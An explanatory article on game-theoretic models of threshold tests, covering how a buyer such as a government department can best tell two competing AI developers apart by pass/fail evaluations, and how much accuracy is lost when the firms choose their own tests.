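# When competing AI developers choose their own tests: how the choice of evaluations affects a principal's ability to pick the better firm

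## The setting: two firms, one principal and pass/fail tests

Buyers and regulators often have to choose between products whose quality they cannot observe, so they rely on test results. How much they learn depends on how hard the tests are and who picked them. Researchers in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, have worked out which tests a buyer should set, which tests competing firms would pick for themselves, and how much worse the buyer does when the firms choose the tests.

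Suppose a government department wants an AI model to help its staff review grant applications, and two developers each offer one. The department knows which test each model took and whether it passed. One model passed an easy test, and the other failed a hard one. The department must buy one of them and wants the better model.

Real purchases involve more evidence than this, but the buyer is realistic. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the US government, describes its USAi platform as a place where federal agencies can explore AI models before deciding what to buy. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed to help GSA develop methods for evaluating models on that platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*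 (2026).

Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, solved a simplified version with two products and two possible test results. They wrote about firms in general, and also applied the model to certification agencies, academic journals and students choosing classes. Treating the firms as AI developers is an interpretation. Under it, the companies are the strategic players and choose which tests their products take. The AI systems make no choices, so the model doesn't cover a system that deliberately does badly on a test.

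### The parts of the model

The *principal*, which is the department in the example, must select one firm and relies on test results to do so. Each *firm* has one product and cares only about being selected. *Quality* is the single number the principal would use to rank the products if it could see that number. A *threshold test* is a pass/fail test that a product passes exactly when its quality reaches a set level. The principal learns only whether the product passed, so a product that barely reaches the level looks the same as one that far exceeds it.

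The principal wants to avoid selecting the worse product, and the *error probability* is the chance that it does so anyway. If the principal ignored the tests and tossed a coin, the error probability would be one half. Among the arrangements that Banerjee and colleagues compare, it is lowest, at about 17 per cent, when the principal sets two well-chosen tests, and highest, at 25 per cent, when both products must take the same test. When the firms choose freely, it is about 23 per cent.

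### Difficulty as a chance of failing

Before any testing, the principal and the firms all believe that the two products' qualities are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, the *common prior*. The units of quality do not matter, because each test's pass level can be restated as its *difficulty*, θ, the probability that a product drawn from the common prior fails the test.

Suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a test has its pass level at 115. About 84 per cent of products fall short of that level, so θ is 0.84. The same conversion applies to product quality. A product with a quality of 100 is better than half of all products and gets the value 0.5, and one with a quality of 115 gets 0.84. In general, if Ψ(x) is the probability that quality is at most x, a pass level σ becomes θ = Ψ(σ) and a quality X becomes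 Ψ(X).

On the new scale, quality is uniform between 0 and 1 as long as the original distribution is continuous. A product has a 30 per cent chance of landing in the bottom 30 per cent of its own distribution, and the same holds for every other percentage. It therefore passes a test of difficulty θ with probability 1 − θ.

The conversion loses nothing because it keeps the order of the products. Only the order matters here, since the firms want to be selected and the principal wants to pick the better product, however small the difference. A department that could accept a slightly worse model but not a much worse one would need the original units. Banerjee and colleagues mention that goal, maximising the expected quality of the selected product, as a different problem.

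Tests with θ = 0 or θ = 1 are useless for ranking products, because every product passes the first and none passes the second. AI benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to score models, come close to both extremes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable, and that its later models o1 and o3 would probably both ace the older benchmark WinoGrande.

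### Which product the principal selects

A test result narrows the range of a product's possible quality. If the product passed a test of difficulty θ, its quality is between θ and 1, with an average of (1 + θ)/2. If it failed, its quality is between 0 and θ, with an average of θ/2.

The selection rule follows from these two formulas. The average is at least one half after a pass and at most one half after a fail, so if only one product passes, the principal picks it, however hard the tests were. Both averages rise with θ, so if both products pass or both fail, the principal picks the one that faced the harder test. If the results match and the tests were equally hard, the principal tosses a coin.

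When both products fail, the principal prefers the one that failed the harder test because its average quality is higher. Suppose one product failed a test with θ = 0.8 and the other failed a test with θ = 0.3. The first could be anywhere in the bottom 80 per cent of the quality range, with an average of 0.4, while the second must be in the bottom 30 per cent, with an average of 0.15.

Comparing averages is a shortcut, since the principal wants the product more likely to be the better one. Calculating that probability directly leads to the same choice. If both products fail, the one with the hard test has a 62.5 per cent chance of lying between 0.3 and 0.8, where it is certain to be better than its rival. In the remaining 37.5 per cent, both products lie below 0.3 and either is equally likely to be ahead. By choosing the product with the hard test, the principal is right with probability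 0.625 + 0.1875, or about 81 per cent. The same method gives the other cases for this pair of tests.

| Hard test (θ = 0.8) | Easy test (θ = 0.3) | Average quality, hard / easy | Principal selects | Chance of this outcome | Chance the selection is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.90 / 0.65 | Product with hard test | 14% | 86% |
| Pass | Fail | 0.90 / 0.15 | Product with hard test | 6% | 100% |
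| Fail | Pass | 0.40 / 0.65 | Product with easy test | 56% | 78% |
| Fail | Fail | 0.40 / 0.15 | Product with hard test | 24% | 81% |

The department in the example is in the third row. It should buy the model that passed the easy test, and with these difficulties it will be right about 78 per cent of the time. This outcome is the most common and the least reliable. It becomes less reliable still as the easy test gets easier and the hard test gets harder. If one firm passes at θ = 0.05 and the other fails at θ = 0.95, the principal should still choose the firm that passed, but it will be right only 55 per cent of the time.

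The rule gives each firm conflicting incentives. A firm is more likely to pass an easier test, and a pass always beats a fail. But if both firms pass or both fail, the one with the harder test wins.

### From one owner to two competitors

In an earlier model, a single firm faces a similar trade-off. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes the owner of a technology, a security or a piece of writing who needs to persuade others of its worth. The owner picks a certifier, such as a standards body or a journal, which studies the product and either endorses it or declines to. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with owners. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement is more persuasive.

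In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a user's benefit from a proposal is a + b + c. Everyone knows a, the strength of the proposal. Neither the owner nor the users know b, the hidden part of its quality. The owner's concessions to users, such as a cheaper licence, are c, and they reduce the owner's profit π(c). The certifier learns b and endorses the proposal if a + b + c + απ(c) is at least zero, where α is the weight it gives to the owner's profit. Since b is the only unknown, the certifier is in effect setting a pass level for b. This level is lower when the certifier gives more weight to the owner's profit, so the owner's choice of certifier determines how hard the test is to pass.

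Suppose there are no concessions, quality ranges from 0 to 1, and users adopt only products that they expect to have a quality of at least 0.7. An endorsement at difficulty θ implies an average quality of (1 + θ)/2, which reaches 0.7 when θ is 0.4. The owner picks that difficulty because passing an easier test would not persuade users, and a harder test would only add to the risk of failing.

The full model predicts that owners of stronger technologies go to friendlier certifiers and concede less. Chiao and colleagues compared the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations and found, as expected, that the more an organisation favoured technology owners, the weaker the concessions it demanded of them. This is only a correlation, but it held when they controlled for differences between industries, and it suggests that the trade-off matters outside the theory.

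Banerjee and colleagues added a second firm and removed the fixed bar of 0.7. A firm now has to beat its rival's result, and its best test depends on which test the rival takes. Lerner and Tirole had also looked at competing owners but, according to the later paper, only in one very specific example.

In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, because neither would be better off switching sides alone. Some games have no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with a one-third chance of each move. Choosing at random according to fixed probabilities is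 called a *mixed strategy*.

As in rock-paper-scissors, a firm that always makes the same choice can be beaten. If both firms take the test that half of all products fail, each wins half the time. But a firm that moves to a slightly harder test wins whenever both pass or both fail, which raises its chance of selection to almost 75 per cent. Against a rival that always takes a test that 90 per cent of products fail, a firm can take a test that every product passes and win nine times in ten. Whatever single test a firm is known to use, its rival has a reply that wins at least about three quarters of the time, so both firms have to choose at random among tests. In equilibrium each wins exactly half the time, since either could secure that much by copying the other's strategy.

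### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The model assumes two firms with the same prior and one dimension of quality. The firms commit to their tests, which have no noise, and each test's difficulty and outcome are public. Neither firm can put in effort to improve its product or its test result. The principal must take one of the two products, whereas a real department could turn both down.

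A single dimension of quality is a fairly good approximation. Ho and colleagues fitted one capability number per model to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number cannot really capture what a model can do, but their predictions fit well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so different tests rank models in similar but not identical ways. The remaining variation also has a pattern, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names after Anthropic's Claude models. In the data of Ho and colleagues, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Such differences matter most when the competitors are close. In late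 2025 the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so a department choosing between two leading models may find that the better one depends on the task.

Noise is a related problem. Ho and colleagues treat a benchmark score as a smooth S-shaped function of capability, with no sharp jump from failure to success. If the score always rises with capability, a rule such as "at least 80 per cent correct" is still a threshold test, because it corresponds to one exact level of capability. But scores scatter around the curve, so two equally capable models can land on opposite sides of the pass mark.

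The assumption that the difficulty of each test is publicly known fits less well. The principal needs to know which of two tests is harder, and this is difficult to judge for new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high. The assumption of equal priors is also doubtful. A buyer knows the developers' track records, and if it already expects one to be better, it no longer has reason to choose at random when both get the same result on equally hard tests.

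The assumption that fits AI developers worst is probably *commitment*, meaning that a firm fixes its test before it knows the result and cannot hide the outcome. Banerjee and colleagues defend this assumption for firms whose products vary from batch to batch, and for intermediaries such as head hunters, who vet candidates they do not yet know well. They accept that reality lies somewhere between full commitment and none. A finished AI model does not vary from batch to batch, and its developer can run a public benchmark privately before deciding whether to mention it. Commitment is more plausible when an outside body runs a test that the developer has not seen and publishes the result whatever it is.

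In the model, the firms' quality is also fixed before they choose their tests. But AI developers keep training their systems, and can train them with particular tests in mind, so the choice of test may change the product as well as what the principal learns about it.

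## When the principal assigns the tests

Suppose the department from the earlier example can decide which test each developer's model takes. Banerjee and colleagues worked out the lowest error probability it can achieve under three rules: it must give both models the same test, it can pick a different test for each, or it must draw each model's test separately from one distribution.

### The same test for both products

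When both products take a test of difficulty θ, the principal makes mistakes only if the results match, because a product that passes is certainly better than one that fails the same test. Both products fail with probability θ², and both pass with probability (1 − θ)². In these cases the principal tosses a coin and is wrong half the time, so the error probability is

½(θ² + (1 − θ)²) = ¼ + (θ − ½)².

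The error is smallest at θ = ½, so the best common test is the *median test*, which half of all products pass, with an error of 25 per cent. With a test that 90 per cent of products fail, the error is 41 per cent, because both products usually fail and the principal learns little.

The principal would do just as well by giving the median test to only one of the products. Suppose the department tests one model, buys it if it passes, and buys the untested one if it fails. A model that passes is in the upper half of the quality range. The untested model has a one-half chance of also being in the upper half and, if it is, a one-half chance of being the better of the two. So the department is wrong a quarter of the time after a pass, and by the same reasoning a quarter of the time after a fail. If it tests both models, it knows which is better when the results differ but has to guess when they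 match, so on average it is still wrong a quarter of the time.

### A different test for each product

Now suppose one product takes a test of difficulty θ₁ and the other takes a harder test of difficulty θ₂. The two pass levels divide the quality range into three intervals: below θ₁, between θ₁ and θ₂, and above θ₂.

If the two products lie in different intervals, the principal always picks the better one, whichever product took which test. For example, suppose one product is in the top interval and its rival is in the middle one. If the better product took the hard test, both pass, and the principal picks the one that passed the hard test. If the better product took the easy test, it passes while its rival fails the hard test, and the principal picks the one that passed. The same reasoning covers the other combinations.

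If both products lie in the same interval, the results depend only on which interval it is. In the bottom interval both fail, and in the top interval both pass, so the principal picks the product with the hard test. In the middle interval the principal picks the product with the easy test, which is the only one to pass. None of this depends on which product is better, so the principal is wrong half the time. The error probability is half the chance that the products share an interval:

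½(θ₁² + (θ₂ − θ₁)² + (1 − θ₂)²).

The three lengths add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The best tests are therefore at 1/3 and 2/3, and the error is ½ × 3 × 1/9 = 1/6. This is a third lower than with the median test.

On the earlier bell curve, centred on 100, the pass levels would be about 93.5 and 106.5. The department would see one of four outcomes.

| Hard test (θ = 2/3) | Easy test (θ = 1/3) | Principal selects | Chance of this outcome | Chance the selection is right |
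|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Product with hard test | 22% | 75% |
| Pass | Fail | Product with hard test | 11% | 100% |
| Fail | Pass | Product with easy test | 44% | 87.5% |
| Fail | Fail | Product with hard test | 22% | 75% |

With the median test, the department knows which firm is better half the time and has no evidence to guide its choice the other half. Using unequal tests rarely makes it certain, but always gives it some evidence about which firm is better.

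Unequal tests are better on average, though not for every pair of products. If the qualities are 0.55 and 0.9, both products pass the median test and the department picks one at random, whereas tests at 1/3 and 2/3 always identify the better one. If the qualities are 0.45 and 0.55, only the median test reliably identifies the better one.

The difficulties do not have to be exactly right, which helps when difficulty is hard to estimate, as it is for new AI benchmarks. Tests with difficulties of 0.4 and 0.6 give an error of 18 per cent, and tests with difficulties of 0.3 and 0.8 give 19 per cent.

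### Why equal firms should get unequal tests

The principal can have reason to test the two firms differently even though they look identical before testing. A second test is useful only if it gives the principal new information, and two tests at the same level divide the quality range at only one point.

An earlier result about auctions illustrates this. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) studies a seller who wants an item to go to the bidder who values it most, but lets each bidder send only one of two messages. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best arrangement is for one to announce whether its value exceeds 1/3 and the other whether its value exceeds 2/3. The winner's value then averages 0.648, compared with 0.625 under the best arrangement that treats the bidders alike, 0.5 under a random choice, and 0.667 under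 full information.

Each of these thresholds is the average of the other bidder's value in the cases where the threshold matters. The same reasoning applies to the two products. The result of the easy test matters only when the other product has failed the hard test, because a product that passes the hard test wins anyway. That failed product lies between 0 and 2/3, so the best threshold for the easy test is the midpoint, 1/3. Similarly, the result of the hard test matters only when the other product has passed the easy test. That product lies between 1/3 and 1, so the best threshold for the hard test is the midpoint, 2/3.

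### Whether unequal tests are fair

When the principal gives one firm a hard test and the other an easy one, the firm with the hard test wins with probability 5/9 and its rival with probability 4/9. A firm that loses may have some reason to feel cheated, and it has more reason if it took the easy test. How much a particular product gains or loses from the assignment depends on its quality.

| Quality of the product | Chance of selection with the hard test | Chance of selection with the easy test |
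|---|---|---|
| Top third | 100% | 67% |
| Middle third | 33% | 67% |
| Bottom third | 33% | 0% |
| Average | 56% | 44% |

The principal can even out the firms' average chances of winning with only a small increase in error. With tests at about 0.29 and 0.71, each firm wins exactly half the time, and Banerjee and colleagues give the error as about 17.2 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent at the optimum. But a product of middling quality would still do better with the easy test.

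Another remedy is to toss a coin to decide which firm gets which test. This leaves the error at 1/6 and gives the firms identical prospects before the toss. Heese (2022), in *Selecting candidates*, recommends the same step for employers who test job applicants, and calls the procedure non-discriminatory because it doesn't depend on who the applicant is. Strong firms should welcome the coin toss, because it gives a product in the top third an 83 per cent chance of selection, compared with 75 per cent if both products take the median test. After the toss, however, one firm still faces a harder test than the other, and some principals may not be allowed to accept that.

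The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* requires public buyers to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies doing otherwise. In the model, the firms look identical before testing, so no such difference exists. Even when different treatment is justified, the buyer must take all reasonable steps to avoid an unfair advantage or disadvantage. While the law was still a bill, the minister explained in the *Letter from Lord True to Lord Wallace* (2022) that it aimed to let suppliers compete on equal terms. A buyer could argue that a coin toss does this, because both suppliers enter the same lottery. A losing supplier could answer that the terms were no longer equal after the toss.

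US federal rules have been more permissive. Under *Part 1* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in the version effective 13 March 2026, agencies must be fair and impartial to contractors, but contractors "need not be treated the same". This wording may not last, because an overhaul of the regulation has largely removed, streamlined or relocated the guiding principles that include it, as the law firm Thompson Hine reports in *FAR Part 1*.

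### Independent random assignment

Under *independent random assignment*, the principal chooses one distribution of difficulties and draws a test from it for each firm separately. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a principal might need to do this to be fair after the event. The fairness is limited, because two draws from a continuous distribution almost never match, so the firms still take different tests. Each firm benefits from having a test that does not depend on its rival's.

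To find the error, take two products with qualities x and y, where x is higher. Let G(x) be the probability that a test drawn by the principal has a difficulty of at most x. A test separates the products if its difficulty falls between y and x, which happens with probability G(x) − G(y). If either of the two tests falls in this gap, the products are in different intervals and the principal picks the better one. If both tests miss the gap, the principal is wrong half the time. Because the draws are independent, both miss with probability (1 − G(x) + G(y))². Averaging over all pairs of products gives

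I(G) = ∫₀¹ ∫₀ˣ (1 − G(x) + G(y))² dy dx.

The factor of one half is gone because the integral covers only the pairs in which x is the higher quality, which are half of all pairs.

Drawing difficulties uniformly from the whole range between 0 and 1 is no better than giving both products the median test. With uniform draws, G(x) = x, so the chance that both tests miss a gap of width d is (1 − d)². Gaps of width d occur in proportion to 1 − d, since wide gaps fit into the range in fewer places. The integral becomes ∫₀¹ (1 − d)³ dd = 1/4, the same as for the median test. The draws produce different tests, but many are so easy or so hard that they reveal little.

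To do better, the principal should avoid the extremes. How far to avoid them follows from considering one test at a time. Suppose one firm's test comes from G, with an average difficulty of μ, and the principal sets the other firm's test at z. If the rival's test has difficulty θ, the formula for two tests shows that raising z slightly changes the error at the rate 2z − θ when θ is above z, and 2z − θ − 1 when θ is below z. Averaged over the rival's possible tests, the rate is

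2z − μ − G(z).

At the optimum, this must be zero throughout the range from which the principal draws. If some difficulties in the range gave a lower error than others, the principal could improve by drawing them more often. So G(z) = 2z − μ, which is a uniform distribution from μ/2 to (1 + μ)/2. The midpoint of this range must equal the average, μ, so μ = 1/2 and the range is from 1/4 to 3/4.

Under this distribution, the error is the same wherever one of the tests lies in the range, so we can calculate it with that test at ½. By symmetry, we can treat the other test as uniform between ¼ and ½. The average of θ² is 7/48, the average of (½ − θ)² is 1/48, and the top interval contributes ¼, or 12/48. The error is half the total, or 5/24.

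Banerjee and colleagues prove that no other distribution does as well as the uniform distribution on [1/4, 3/4]. They consider a principal who draws each test from it with probability 1 − t and from another distribution with probability t. The error then has the form 5/24 + At + Bt².

The coefficient A depends on the error when only one of the two tests comes from the rival distribution. The error stays at 5/24 if that test lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise rises by the square of the test's distance from the nearer end of that range. So A cannot be negative. The coefficient B is an average of squared differences between the two distributions, so it is positive unless they are the same. When t = 1, both tests come from the rival distribution and the error is above 5/24.

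The best independent draw gives about 20.8 per cent, which is better than the median test and better than the 23 per cent or so that results when the firms choose freely. It is worse than the best pair of assigned tests because independent draws sometimes land close together, and the principal then learns little more from two tests than from one.

### Ranking more than two firms

With more than two firms, the principal may want to find the best product or to rank them all. Banerjee and colleagues solve the ranking problem, in which the principal wants as few pairs as possible in the wrong order, such as when a department draws up a ranked list of approved suppliers. The principal orders each pair by the same selection rule as with two firms.

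Each pair of firms contributes an error given by the formula for two tests, so the principal has to minimise the sum over all pairs. Number the firms from the easiest test to the hardest. The rates of change used above apply here too. For firm i, each rival with a harder test contributes 2θᵢ − θⱼ, and each of the i − 1 rivals with an easier test contributes 2θᵢ − θⱼ − 1. Setting the total to zero gives

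(2n − 1)θᵢ = (i − 1) + S,

where S is the sum of all n difficulties. Adding up these equations for all the firms shows that S = n/2, so

θᵢ = (n + 2(i − 1))/(4n − 2).

The resulting fraction of misranked pairs is (5n − 4)/(12(2n − 1)).

| Number of firms | Best test difficulties | Misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33, 0.67 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 18.3% |
| 5 | 0.28, 0.39, 0.50, 0.61, 0.72 | 19.4% |
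| 10 | Evenly spaced from 0.26 to 0.74 | 20.2% |

As n grows, the constants −4 and −1 stop mattering and the fraction approaches 5/24. The tests, always evenly spaced, spread out to fill the range from 1/4 to 3/4, so both the range and the error match those of the best independent draw. With two firms, the principal can choose both tests to suit a single comparison, but with a hundred, each test has to serve in 99 comparisons. The tests of two firms picked at random then look much like two independent draws from the range, so coordinating the tests brings almost no benefit.

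### Selecting one candidate from many

Heese studies a principal who wants to select one of several candidates for a job or a task. This principal maximises the expected quality of whoever gets the job, which is a slightly different goal from maximising the chance of picking the best candidate. The principal can also turn all the candidates down and take an outside option worth as much as an average untested candidate.

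Heese allows any pass/fail test that better candidates are more likely to pass, including tests with an element of chance, and proves that threshold tests are best. Among all tests that let through the same share of candidates, a threshold test gives the highest average quality among those who pass. Heese also proves that it is never optimal to test all candidates at the same difficulty.

The principal gives the job to the candidate with the hardest test among those who pass. A candidate's result therefore matters only if everyone with a harder test has failed. If the principal then rejects this candidate, only those with easier tests remain, so the pass level should equal the expected quality from continuing with them. Each extra candidate raises that expected quality, so each pass level is higher than the one before. Blumrosen and colleagues had found the same rule for auctions in which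 the seller can keep the item.

If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outside option is worth 0.5, the pass levels for five candidates are 0.5, 0.625, 0.695, 0.742 and 0.775. For two candidates they are 0.5 and 0.625, and even the easier of these tests is well above 1/3. A candidate who fails a test at 1/3 is worse than the outside option, but so is a candidate who passes it with a quality of 0.4, so the principal has no use for such an easy test.

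Unequal tests are optimal, but the loss from using a common test can be small. In this example with two candidates, the best unequal tests give an expected quality of 0.695, and the best common test, at about 0.58, gives 0.692. With five candidates, the figures are 0.800 and 0.791. An employer who finds it much simpler to run one standard test may reasonably accept that loss. The case for unequal tests is stronger when the principal must choose one of two firms, as in the model of Banerjee and colleagues, where unequal tests reduce the error from 1/4 to 1/6.

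Unequal tests remain optimal in Heese's model when the principal tests candidates one after another. Each new candidate faces a harder test than any candidate who has already passed, and the job goes to the last candidate to pass. Heese warns that this could disadvantage some groups if the order of testing were related to characteristics other than quality.

### Asking the firms about their own quality

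Heese also considers what happens if the principal asks the candidates how good they are. Without tests, the principal learns nothing from the answers, because all candidates want the job equally and each gives whichever answer is most likely to win it, regardless of quality.

The principal can pick the best candidate every time by combining the answers with tests. It tests each candidate at the level the candidate reported, and selects the one with the highest report among those who pass. Suppose two AI developers know that their models have qualities of 0.72 and 0.64, and report these figures to the department. Both models pass, and the department buys the better one. If the weaker developer had claimed 0.8, its model would have failed the test and lost. If it had claimed 0.5, its model would have passed but lost to any rival reporting more than 0.5. Neither lie can help, so honest reporting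 is an equilibrium.

This is a large improvement on an error of 1/6, and it still uses only one pass/fail test per product. But it requires developers to know their own quality exactly, whereas in the model of Banerjee and colleagues they know no more than the principal does. It also requires a noiseless test for every possible level of quality. An honest developer's product is exactly at the pass mark, so the slightest unfavorable noise would make it fail. Noisy tests would therefore give developers a reason to understate their quality.

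## When each firm chooses its own test

Now suppose the department lets each developer choose the test for its own model. Each developer chooses without knowing its rival's choice. The department then sees both tests and both results, and follows the same selection rule as before.

Under that rule, the firm with the harder test loses only if it fails and its rival passes. If the easier test has difficulty θ₁ and the harder one θ₂, the firm with the harder test fails with probability θ₂ and its rival passes with probability 1 − θ₁. The firm with the harder test therefore wins with probability

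1 − θ₂(1 − θ₁),

and its rival wins with probability θ₂(1 − θ₁). If the tests are equally hard, each firm wins half the time.

### Why a slightly harder test pays

If one firm chooses the median test, a rival with a slightly harder test wins with a probability of almost 1 − ½ × ½, the 75 per cent mentioned earlier.

A bigger step helps the firm less. With a test at 0.7 it would win 65 per cent of the time, and with one at 0.9 only 55 per cent, because the firm fails more often and gains nothing further when the results match. Easier tests are worse still. The firm would win 30 per cent of the time with a test at 0.4, and 50 per cent with a test that every product passes.

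The same holds for any other test the rival might take. If the rival takes a test of difficulty t, a firm that takes a slightly harder one wins with probability about 1 − t(1 − t), which is never less than three quarters. The best easier test is the one that every product passes. A firm that takes it wins whenever the rival fails, so its chance of winning is t. The slightly harder test improves that chance by (1 − t)², which shrinks as t rises but reaches zero only when t = 1.

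| Rival's test | Chance of winning with a slightly harder test | Chance of winning with a test that every product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% |
| 1 | No harder test exists | 100% |

If the firms took turns replying to each other's latest choice, they would keep moving to harder tests until they approached one that no product passes. If one firm chose that test, its rival would win for certain with a test that every product passes. At this exact extreme, the principal learns nothing from the results, and the rival wins only because the rule favours a pass. Against a test at 0.99, the principal has a real reason to prefer the pass, and the rival wins 99 per cent of the time. But a test that every product passes loses almost every time to a slightly harder one, so the firms would start again from the easiest tests and move to harder ones.

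Therefore, no fixed pair of tests is stable. In a stable pair, each firm would have to win about three quarters of the time or more, which is impossible because their chances of winning add up to 1.

The principal's favourite pair of tests, 1/3 and 2/3, shows how strong the temptation is. The firm with the easy test wins 4/9 of the time and the firm with the hard test wins 5/9, but either could win almost 7/9 of the time by moving its test to just above the other firm's. The two firms could agree to use these tests and toss a coin for the harder one. Neither would lose anything on average, but each would have a reason to break the agreement.

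A harder test raises the average quality that the principal infers after either result, but it makes a pass less likely. It doesn't change the product, and the overall average is ½ for every θ. *A Game of Random Variables* (Hulko and Whitmeyer, 2017) studies a more general contest in which each player picks any probability distribution between 0 and 1 with a given average, and the player with the highest draw wins. If all the others always draw exactly the average, one player can accept a tiny chance of drawing 0 in return for drawing slightly above the average the rest of the time, and then wins almost always. A firm that takes a slightly harder test than its rival makes a similar trade.

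With two players and an average of ½, the solution to that contest is for each player to draw uniformly between 0 and 1. Firms with pass/fail tests cannot produce this uniform distribution of inferred qualities, however they mix their tests, so their equilibrium is different.

### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose the rival draws its test from a distribution with density f, and let F(θ) be the probability that its test has a difficulty of at most θ. A firm that takes a test of difficulty θ has the harder test if the rival's test, t, is below θ, and the easier one if t is above θ. Averaging the two formulas for winning over all the rival's possible tests gives

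P(θ) = ∫₀^θ (1 − θ(1 − t)) f(t) dt + ∫_θ^1 t(1 − θ) f(t) dt.

Let φ be the average difficulty of the rival's tests, which is also the rival's overall chance of failing, and let K(θ) be the integral of F from 0 to θ. Integration by parts then gives

P(θ) = (1 − θ)φ + (θ² + (1 − θ)²)F(θ) + (1 − 2θ)K(θ).

Since each firm wins half the time in equilibrium, it must win exactly half the time with each test it uses. If it won less often with some tests than with others, it would stop using them.

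The formula for P(θ) assumes that the rival spreads its choices smoothly. Banerjee and colleagues prove that both firms do this in equilibrium, and that their choices cover the whole range from 0 to 1. If a firm chose one particular test with positive probability, its rival could gain by switching from that test, or one just below it, to one just above it.

Gaps are impossible for a different reason. If one firm never used tests between 0.6 and 0.7, its rival would never take a test at 0.7, because a test just above 0.6 is easier to pass and outranks the same competing tests. The rival would also avoid tests slightly above 0.7, so its own gap would be wider. The first firm would respond in the same way, so the gap would have to extend to the top of the range.

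Since the firms use the whole range, they must be willing to take the test that every product passes. A firm with that test wins exactly when its rival fails, so its chance of winning is φ, which must equal ½. The gap cannot extend to the top of the range either. If the hardest test in use had difficulty h < 1, a firm taking it would win with probability 1 − h/2, which is more than ½.

With φ = ½, the condition P(θ) = ½ becomes

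(θ² + (1 − θ)²)F(θ) + (1 − 2θ)K(θ) = θ/2.

This is a differential equation, because F is the derivative of K. To solve it, write r for the square root of θ² + (1 − θ)² and divide both sides by r³. The derivative of 1/r is (1 − 2θ)/r³, so the left side is now the derivative of K/r:

d/dθ (K/r) = θ/(2r³).

K is zero at θ = 0, and integrating from there gives K = ½(r − (1 − θ)). Differentiating once gives the distribution, and differentiating again gives the density:

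F(θ) = ½(1 − (1 − 2θ)/√(θ² + (1 − θ)²)),

f(θ) = 1/(2(θ² + (1 − θ)²)^(3/2)).

This is the only equilibrium, and both firms use the same distribution. The next table shows how a firm fares with different tests when its rival uses that distribution.

| Difficulty of the firm's test | Chance of passing | Chance of winning after a pass | Chance of winning after a fail | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
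| 0 | 100% | 50% | – | 50% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 66% | 3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 97% | 34% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | – | 50% | 50% |

A harder test raises a firm's chance of winning after either a pass or a fail, but it also makes a pass less likely. In equilibrium the two effects cancel exactly. The equilibrium strategy therefore wins half the time whatever test the rival chooses, even a bad one. If the rival always takes the median test, a firm could win almost 75 per cent of the time with a different strategy, but the equilibrium strategy still wins only half.

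### Which tests the firms take

Tests near the median are the most common. The density there is about 1.41, compared with 0.5 at either end of the range.

A firm that makes its test slightly harder becomes less likely to pass, and each lost pass lowers its chance of winning by the difference between its chances after a pass and after a fail. In return, it overtakes any rival whose test was only slightly harder than its own, which helps if their results match. Overtaking helps least at the median, where results match only half the time. Losing a pass also lowers the firm's chance of winning most there, by 71 percentage points compared with 50 at the ends. The firm is indifferent only if there are enough rival tests nearby to overtake, so the density of tests has to be highest at the median.

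Each firm wants a harder test than its rival's, but hard tests are no more common than easy ones because products often fail them. At the extremes, a firm whose test every product passes wins in exactly the same cases as a firm whose test no product passes, which is when the rival's product fails.

The firms still choose extreme tests much more often than the principal would like. The best independent random assignment uses only difficulties from 1/4 to 3/4, but about 37 per cent of the tests firms choose lie outside this range, half below it and half above.

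| Difficulty | Share of tests under free choice | Share under the best independent random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 18% | 0% |

On the earlier bell curve, 18 per cent of the chosen pass levels would be below about 90 and another 18 per cent above about 110.

If the firms chose their own tests, they wouldn't keep to the principal's preferred range. If one firm drew its test evenly from 1/4 to 3/4, the other could win 62.5 per cent of the time by always taking the test at 3/4, but only 37.5 per cent of the time by always taking the test at 1/4. Both firms would therefore move towards the hard end of the range. Because they would often fail there, very easy tests would then become worth taking.

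### The error and the price of anarchy

As before, the principal's error is half the chance that neither test separates the two products. Let m be the chance that a given test separates two random products, and v the chance that both tests do. At least one test separates them with probability 2m − v, so the error is ½(1 − 2m + v).

For the equilibrium distribution, m = 1 − ln(1 + √2)/√2, or about 0.377, and v = 1 − π/4, or about 0.215. The error is therefore

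ln(1 + √2)/√2 − π/8 ≈ 0.2305.

Banerjee and colleagues calculate it numerically and print 0.23056, which is very slightly too high but makes no difference to the comparisons.

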